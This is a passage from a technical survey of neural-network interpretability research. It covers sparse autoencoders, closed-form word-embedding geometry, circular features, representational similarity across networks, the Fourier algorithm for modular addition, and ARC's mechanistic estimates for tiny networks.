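| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of units, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

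If a partly random dictionary scores this well, high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. However, one of the baselines can still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but each could move until it had a cosine of 0.6 with some useful direction, compared with a typical cosine of 0.02 between random vectors in 2,304 dimensions. A cosine of 0.6 is still below the 0.8 required for a match in the synthetic test.

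A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can also train a linear probe on labelled examples, or steer the model with the difference between its average activations with and without the concept. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which SAEs generalised poorly or underperformed on practical tasks of this kind. The main remaining reason to use an SAE is that it needs no labels and can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

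Superposition also causes problems for the simpler methods. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a steering vector computed from limited data can include features that happen to co-occur with the target. For example, if the "formal" texts in the sample mention law more often than the "informal" ones, the formality vector will also push the model towards legal topics.

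### Deriving word vectors from word counts

For word embeddings, researchers don't have to search for the features, because they can calculate them from the text. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, start from how often two words occur near each other. Let r be this frequency divided by the frequency we would expect if words were independent. Then define

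M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

for each pair of words. M is 0 for unrelated words, 1 if they occur together three times as often as chance, −1 if they do so a third as often, and −2 if they never do.

Word2Vec adjusts word vectors so that their dot products reflect how often words occur together. Karkada and colleagues replaced its loss with a simpler approximation and chose a particular weighting of the word pairs. Training then minimises the squared difference between M, a matrix computed from the co-occurrence frequencies, and the matrix of dot products wᵢ·wⱼ. The best d-dimensional vectors come from the d leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. From small starting weights, the model learns these the way a deep linear network learns its modes.

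They tested the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The task was to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to …".

| Word vectors | Analogies completed |
|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
| Calculated directly from M | 66.3% |
| Calculated from log r instead of M | 8.4% |

The last method fails because log r is minus infinity for words that never occur together, so rare pairs dominate the fit. The calculation from M needs no gradient descent and comes within two points of Word2Vec.

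The leading eigenvectors are easy to interpret. The first three correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia, but the hundredth has no obvious theme. The direction for gender is a combination of a few strong eigenvectors, so a concept can have a direction without being one of the basic features learned in training. The differences for individual pairs, such as king and queen, vary around their average, and analogies work best for relations in which this average is large compared with the variation.

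The theory applies to models that give each word a single vector, whatever its context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops a related account for models that predict the next word. In that account, concepts also emerge as the main components of the training data's statistics.

### Why months form a circle

The same matrix can produce curved arrangements. Suppose each season's name occurs near itself three times as often as chance, near the neighbouring seasons as often as chance, and near the opposite season a third as often. Then M is 1, 0 and −1 for these pairs, and the following vectors have exactly those products:

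spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0), winter (0, −1)

The seasons lie on a circle, in the right order, although the data contained only word counts.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any set of words on a ring, provided that how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between them. For months, the eigenvectors of M are then the waves cos(2πkt/12) and sin(2πkt/12), where t is the month and k is a whole number. The sine and cosine for the same k have equal eigenvalues, so together they trace a circle. The months go round the k = 1 circle once a year, and this circle is the largest. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over six months, the k = 2 circle has about half the radius of the k = 1 circle, and the k = 3 circle about a third. In a three-dimensional plot,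 these smaller waves look like ripples on the main circle.

Sequences with two ends, such as historical years, form open curves with ripples. A linear probe can still read the year from them, because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. A linear probe can therefore work well even when the concept has no single direction.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the prediction on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. Distance alone explained 87% of the variation in how often pairs of months occurred together. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months' names.

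They also extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, two chords occur close together about as often after we shift all chords by the same interval or swap major and minor in a particular way. The theory predicts two interleaved circles for the 24 major and minor chords, and the match was 0.98. It also predicts patterns on a sphere for stars and other objects in the sky, and these appeared in five of seven language models. Word vectors from four astronomy books matched the true positions much less well, with a cosine of 0.55, about what theory predicts for such a small sample.

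In the 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences of months with each other from a matrix of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in the 1,000-dimensional vectors. Other words carry the same information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", and so many words are seasonal that deleting the entries hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

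The predicted shapes also appear in large language models, but the theory has not been proved for these models. It also can't describe how context changes a representation. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. When the prompt makes the meaning clear, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer.

### Are features single directions?

A single direction can't adequately represent the four seasons when spring, summer, autumn and winter are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first coordinate separates spring from autumn but is 0 for both summer and winter, and any other direction also fails to separate some seasons clearly or puts them in the wrong order. A quarter turn moves every season to the next one, but adding a fixed vector can't. For example, adding (−1, 1) turns spring into summer but moves summer to (−1, 2) instead of autumn.

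Language models use such circles in their calculations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped similar SAE directions into clusters and found circles for the days of the week and the months. They then asked models questions such as which day is two days after Monday, and moving the activations along the circle changed the answers as predicted. These two-dimensional features don't split into independent one-dimensional ones, because the two coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. Bhalla and colleagues also found smooth curves for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, and moving along them changed the model's outputs gradually.

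These results refute the strong hypothesis if "linear" means one-dimensional. Chris Olah, who worked on the superposition paper, argues in Anthropic's updates that one-dimensionality was never the important part. He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and a longer vector means a more intense feature. A circle can meet both conditions if the vector's angle represents the day and its length represents how strongly that day is present. Most methods would then need little change, since each point on the circle still has a direction that a probe can detect.

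Some networks don't fit this definition either. Lee and colleagues describe recurrent networks, an older type of language model, that store a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. The length of a vector in these networks indicates position rather than intensity. But most known exceptions in transformers are circles, spirals and other curves, which the broader definition may allow.

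Critics object that a hypothesis can't be refuted if its terms keep changing. A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the hypothesis could be rescued by defining "feature" more vaguely, and calls this "a common move". The objection is fair when applied to the weak hypothesis. But Olah's version does rule something out, as the onion example shows, though he isn't confident that his definition will last.

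Curved features also help to explain how SAEs behave. An SAE could cover a circle with four directions (right, up, left and down). A point halfway between right and up would then need two activations of 0.71, a total of 1.41, while a separate direction for that point would need one activation of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a different unit for each day, and none of these units shows that the days form a circle. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs usually learn a mixture, in which some units cover a small part of a curve and others overlap. They argue that this mixture accounts for several well-known failures. For example, strengthening one unit pushes the activations off the curve, which could make steering unreliable.

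Curved features can't fully explain why SAEs miss features, because the synthetic features in Korznikov and colleagues' test were all straight lines, and three of the four SAE versions missed nearly all of them. Knowing that some features are curved also doesn't make existing SAEs easy to repair. Bhalla and colleagues developed a method that groups units by how often they are active together, and it recovered the original curves in synthetic data. In language models it found both known and new curves, but they consider it unreliable because many units respond to more than one thing.

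## Would another network learn the same features?

Developers retrain and replace models all the time, so researchers who have worked out the features of one network would like their description to hold for the next. But each training run starts from different random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. If the features depend on the seed, researchers have to study every new model from scratch. Separately trained networks tend to agree on which inputs are alike, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds find many of the same directions. The agreement is much weaker for exact distances and for rarer features. Part of the reason is mathematical, since a network's outputs don't fully determine its features.

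### Identifiability and rotations

A model is identifiable if two versions with different weights can't compute the same function. Neural networks almost never meet this condition because, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) explain in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights gives a network with different weights that computes the same function.

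Some layers allow much more than swaps. Suppose a layer without a nonlinearity has two activations, h₁ for "cat" and h₂ for "happy", and the next layer computes 2h₁ + h₂. Rotating the activations by 45° gives

h₁′ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and h₂′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

Suppose the activation h₁ responds to cats and h₂ responds to happiness. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new activations that each respond to both. The next layer can still output 2h₁ + h₂ if its weights change from 2 and 1 to about 0.71 and 2.12. In general, if a matrix R rotates the activations h, the next layer can keep its output the same by replacing its weights V with VRᵀ, because VRᵀRh = Vh.

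A ReLU rules out nearly all of these rotations. Its outputs are never negative, and a rotation that keeps every possible vector of outputs non-negative can't have negative entries. The columns of a rotation matrix are also perpendicular, and two perpendicular columns without negative entries can't both be nonzero in the same row. Each row therefore has a single nonzero entry, a 1, so the rotation only reorders the units. The vectors that pass between a transformer's blocks don't go through a ReLU, so nearly all of the rotations remain possible there. This is one reason to look for features among directions instead of single units.

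Even in a ReLU layer, the task doesn't uniquely determine the units. The two networks in the first section are both right on all four inputs of the sign task, but one has four hidden units and the other has two.

### What unlabelled data can't settle

One set of coordinates might still suit the data better than others. Photographs of a face, for example, might vary with the angle of the head and the brightness of the light. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each such factor has its own coordinate.

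*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that no method can guarantee learning disentangled features, which each correspond to one underlying factor in the data, from unlabelled data alone. The theorem applies when there are two or more factors that vary independently and no restrictions on how they produce the data.

Images alone can't identify the factors that produced them if those factors are independent and Gaussian. Suppose a face's angle z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 are then also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. One program could draw z₁ and z₂ at random and render a face from them, while another could draw u and v, convert them to z₁ and z₂, and render the face in the same way. Both programs produce the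 same distribution of images, so no number of images can show whether the true factors are angle and brightness or the two mixtures. A representation that separates one pair must mix the other. The argument extends to independent factors with other distributions, because we can convert each factor to a Gaussian, mix the results in the same way, and convert back.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, so disentangling may still work in practice. But it needs either labels or assumptions about the model and the data. SAEs, for example, assume that features add up linearly and that only a few are active at once.

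### What equal predictions imply

Labels help a great deal. Roeder and colleagues consider models that give each possible answer y the probability

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the last hidden representation, g(y) is a vector for each answer, and the sum covers all answers. Most classifiers have this form, as do GPT-2, GPT-3 and many contrastive models, which learn to pick the true partner of an input from a set of decoys.

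For any two answers A and B, the sum cancels in the ratio of their probabilities:

ln[p(A|x)/p(B|x)] = f(x)·(g(A) − g(B))

If another network gives exactly the same probabilities, its functions f′ and g′ must produce the same value on the right side of the equation. If the representations have M dimensions, and M pairs of answers have difference vectors that are linearly independent in both networks, these pairs give M equations that determine one representation from the other. The solution is f′(x) = Af(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

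A classifier therefore needs at least M + 1 classes. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with 768 dimensions in its smallest version and about 50,000 tokens. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-18 trained on it meets the requirement with 512 dimensions, but a ResNet-50, with 2,048, does not.

The matrix A can stretch and mix directions as well as rotate them. If a linear probe can read a concept from one network, a suitable probe can read it from the other, but lengths and angles may differ. Even an input's nearest neighbour can change. For example, the point (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2), but stretching the first coordinate threefold moves it to (3, 0), which is farther away than (0, 2).

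The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer and requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. If one network assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.001 and another assigns it 0.00001, their predictions are practically the same, but the logarithms in the proof differ by 4.6. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies predictions that are close but not equal, using models that become increasingly certain of the top answer. The models' predictions converge even if their representations are not linearly related. In practice, Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training.

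Two networks can learn the same features without either having found the factors behind the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that a classifier can recover these factors, again up to a linear map. They assume that the factors lie on a sphere and cluster around one point per class, that different factors never produce the same input, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Real photographs may not fit these assumptions, but the researchers could still recover approximate factors by applying a linear map to the features of networks trained on ImageNet.

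### Measuring similarity

Two networks are unlikely to learn exactly the same representations, so researchers need a measure of how similar they are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map is useless for wide layers. When a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, such a map can turn almost any arrangement of the examples into any other, so the measure gives them all the same score.

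They propose centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Let X and Y contain the two networks' activations, with one row per example and the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

where |·| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, that list how similar each network makes every pair of examples. If X consists of the four corners of a square and Y is the same square rotated, CKA is 1. If Y is the square stretched threefold in one direction, it is 160/204.9 = 0.78.

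Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another network. With the similarity measure CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. With older measures based on canonical correlations, which largely ignore the scale of each direction, the figure was between 1.4% and 15.1%. The networks agreed mostly in the directions with the largest variance. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, they shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

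### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, a position paper proposed that the agreement goes much further. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Their measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours:

overlap = average over inputs of (neighbours that both networks choose) / k

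where each network chooses the k inputs closest to a given one. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike. To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16. With k = 10, that is fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

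Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can make models look similar. For unrelated random activations with n examples and d dimensions, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 examples, it is 0.2 for 256 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) regardless of d, or about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and the same 1,024 examples. Depth inflates both measures because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

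To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. If c is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is (score − c)/(1 − c), or zero if that is negative. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, before | After correction |
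|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (mismatch after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, then counts the links that two models share. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap was always above chance and generally rose with model size. However, such a network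 links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may be why the two overlap measures gave almost the same ranking of model pairs (a correlation of 0.968).

Their result on distances is more convincing. Both scores fell when a shared link counted less the more its length differed between models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, about 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score remained. A stricter test has to lower the scores, but the rise with model size also flattened. Both groups therefore find that models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, but the evidence that models agree on how far apart the inputs are is much weaker.

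### Do sparse autoencoders agree with each other?

Two networks can have similar geometry without having the same individual features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for listing features, but they also start from random weights, so researchers first have to check whether two SAEs trained on the same network find the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the units of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same unit in the other SAE. Two SAEs with about 33,000 units each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their units. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 units shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the units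 in any one appeared in none of the others. The shared fraction fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training. Many of the unshared units still had clear interpretations, so a single SAE misses features that another would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this share varied a lot with the type of SAE. In the table, "stable" features reappear in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

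| SAE type | Active units per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each unit) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

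Unstable features together span much the same subspace in every run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data that had 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in directions with no special arrangement, and SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other 20 lay in one plane, and each reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The SAEs recovered the plane, but their directions within it differed from run to run, much like the rotated activations for "cat" and "happy".

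Agreement between seeds is evidence that an SAE has found something in the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features nearly disappeared, although automatically written explanations of the units could still score well. But agreement doesn't prove the features are correct. Absorption, in which the unit for "starts with S" fails to respond to "short", comes from the sparsity penalty, so the same error could appear with every seed.

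None of these comparisons shows that separately trained networks have the same features, but there is some direct evidence that they do. Huh and colleagues cite a study that found individual units with matching responses across a range of vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite one that matched SAE features between language models with different architectures. We can't tell from either finding what share of all features two networks have in common.

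### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Two networks could also use similar features in different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for whether two networks solve a task in the same way, without first working out what that way is:

1. Find the parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and change them. This produces variants that must still use the same algorithm.
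2. Take two variants of network A and one of network B. Check whether the first variant's representations are closer to those of the other A variant or to those of B, by how well a linear map converts one into the other.
3. Do the same with A and B exchanged, and repeat many times.

If A and B use the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own relatives only about half the time. Sun and Toneva's congruity score is 1 in that case, 0.5 if the variant is closer to its own relatives 15 times out of 20, and 0 if it always is.

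They tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

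Another test used a task in which a language model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models solve this in one way and Pythia models in another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, and it was high even between Pythia models of very different sizes. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one.

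The test still requires some interpretive work to identify which parts of a network matter for the task. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies. Models in one family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. The tests with known algorithms make this less likely, but they used small networks that people had constructed rather than trained.

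### Using one network's features to study another

A description of one network is best treated as a hypothesis about another. The way a layer groups inputs will probably carry over, at least roughly, and so will the directions along which its activations vary most. But a probe or steering vector needs refitting, because even two networks with identical predictions can store the same information in different coordinates.

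Training several SAEs and keeping only the features that recur makes a list of features more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from recurring features, and after brief further training these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. But nobody has shown that a network has a single correct list of features, or that two networks with the same abilities must have the same rare features.

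## How completely can a trained network be described?

Even a correct list of a network's features would not explain how the network turns them into an answer. For networks that add numbers as on a clock (modular addition), researchers have found the algorithm and worked out much of how training produces it. But nobody has fully explained a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, though it has only 432 weights. Whether a description counts as complete depends on its purpose, and two research programmes have set very different standards.

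### Two standards for a description

Simon and colleagues propose a theory of averages, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict a network's test error or the leading directions of a layer without tracking every weight, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule. They prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to worst-case bounds, and accept that the theory will leave out most details.

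Much of their evidence comes from work covered in earlier sections on deep linear networks, the lazy and rich regimes, and maximal update parameterisation. They also cite a single equation that closely follows the whole course of training in realistic networks, provided every step uses the full dataset. It describes gradient descent in tiny steps with an added penalty on sharply curved regions of the loss, and settings such as the learning rate change only the penalty. Other regularities have not yet been derived. For example, a large model's loss falls as a power of its size, data and compute, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

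A theory of this kind could succeed completely and still not explain why a particular network gives a particular answer. The stricter standard is to explain one network's behaviour from its own weights. For networks with more than a few dozen weights, researchers have come closest to meeting this standard on the task of modular addition.

### The Fourier algorithm for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right. From its weights and activations, they worked out the following algorithm:

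1. Place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. Combine the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa·cos wb − sin wa·sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 if c is correct.
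4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

The last step matters because a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues fitted a formula with one coefficient for each of five frequencies, and it explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with the formula's output lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5% was slightly harmful. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

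Researchers call networks that compute the point for a + b, as above, "clocks". Later studies found networks that seemed to work differently. Some, called "pizzas", average the points for a and b, and others do both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of one scheme. In this scheme, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer fits all the sets well. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works similarly: if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

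McCracken and colleagues proved that this scheme can work with a number of frequencies that grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than 10% of its own score. For a modulus of a million, 12 are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every possible frequency.

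A description can also look complicated because researchers have chosen the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn modular multiplication convert it into addition. For example, 2 is 3² modulo 7 and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. These networks had appeared to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm, but only a few frequencies remain if we list the numbers by these exponents instead of by size.

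### Why training finds this algorithm

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on addition modulo 23. After training, each unit's input weights follow a single wave, cos(ωx + φ), where ω is the unit's frequency and φ its phase, or shift. Its output weights follow a wave with the same frequency and exactly twice the phase, cos(ωc + 2φ).

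The doubling makes sense if we replace ReLU with squaring, as He and colleagues do in their theory. For inputs x and y, the unit then computes

(cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))² = 2cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·[1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)]

Multiplying the last cosine by the output weight cos(ωc + 2φ) gives ½cos(ω(x + y − c)) plus a term that contains φ. The first term is the score in the Fourier algorithm. The phases φ of different units are spread evenly around the circle, so the terms that contain φ cancel when the network sums over units.

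The factor with x − y does not cancel. He and colleagues proved that it produces false peaks at 2x and 2y, about half as high as the peak at the correct answer. With a modulus of 23, the correct answer scores 10.5 in suitable units, 2x and 2y score 4.75, and all other answers score −1. The network still gives the correct answer every time, but "it adds the two numbers" is an incomplete description of what it computes.

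The theory also explains how each unit ends up with one frequency. A unit's random initial weights mix all 11 possible frequencies. While the weights are small, each frequency in each unit grows independently of the others. It grows faster if it starts stronger and if its output phase is already close to twice its input phase. Growth accelerates, so a frequency with a small early lead comes to dominate the unit, much as strong modes outgrow weak ones in a deep linear network.

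The proof covers squaring units that start from small weights, but there is good evidence that it also describes ReLU networks. ReLU(z) equals ½(z + |z|), and the part with z cancels across units, leaving |z|, which, like z², is the same for z and −z. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with z² or |z|, the network still got every sum right. With z³, its accuracy fell to 3.6%, no better than guessing.

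He et al. describe the weights as waves from the start, without explaining why waves are the right description. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead uses statistics of the training data to derive which frequencies are selected.

These results also explain grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new sums. Nanda and colleagues found that the Fourier algorithm forms gradually while test accuracy is still low, as features do in recursive feature machines. Accuracy jumps later, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that interfere with the algorithm.

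### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has a stricter test: an explanation must yield a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the network's accuracy or loss that researchers deduce from the weights without running examples. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights for practising such estimates.

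The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number x at a time and update a short list of hidden activations h:

h ← ReLU(Wh + ux)

After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The smallest network has two hidden units and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has ten weights: two in u, four in W and four for the scores.

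ARC built a perfect version by hand. After each input x, its first unit becomes ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂) and its second becomes ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x). The first position's score is h₁ − h₂, and the second's is h₂ − h₁. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the units are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The final scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy sizes. Suppose the first number x is positive and the second is y. After rescaling the units, which doesn't affect the answers, the final activations are ReLU(y − px) and ReLU(qx − y), where p is at most 1 and q at least 1. There are three cases:

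- Only the first unit is active. Then y is at least qx, so x is smaller, and the network picks it.
- Only the second unit is active. Then y is at most px, so y is smaller, and the network picks it.
- Both are active. The answer then depends on whether a·x is larger than b·y, where a and b are positive numbers that combine several weights.

In the third case, the network would be perfect if a and b were equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes when x and y are almost the same. On a plot of x against y, these mistakes fill a thin wedge with an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. Negative values of x add a second wedge. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 radians out of the full circle's 2π, so the error rate is about 1 in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured rate and took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

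### Surprise accounting

A correct estimate could still come from an explanation that is little more than a list of facts about the weights. To detect this, ARC measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking something that had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being true, and finding that it is, adds k bits. ARC also adds any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation.

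| Check on the ten-weight network | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active unit | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients, to one part in 2¹¹, in each of the two regions with both units active | 22 |
| Surprise left over | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

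ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. On this view, training can account for as many coincidences as it had to search for. If an explanation needs more, some of its coincidences probably have a common cause that nobody has found. For the ten-weight network, ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the optimisation separately.

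Larger networks have far too many regions to check every one. The network that reads ten numbers has 432 weights, which hold only 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation that checked every region separately would need far more bits than training could have put into the weights.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network the Alignment Research Center (ARC) analyzed has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Its 32 weights have approximate symmetries, which let researchers treat similar regions together. The resulting estimate is about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the network with ten weights.

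The network with 432 weights is right 95.3% of the time, and here ARC looked for features instead. Two of its units, 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 2 takes over the sum of both units from the previous step. Unit 4 records by how much the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 3, 5 and 4, they give:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
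|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Unit 7 subtracts the latest input from the largest number so far, which gives 5 − 4 = 1 at the end. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the second-to-last input when finding the largest, so it gives 4 − 4 = 0. The two results differ because the number left out, 5, was the largest. Unit 1 leaves out the third-to-last input. Leaving out one number at a time is a sensible way to find the second-largest, because the second-largest becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

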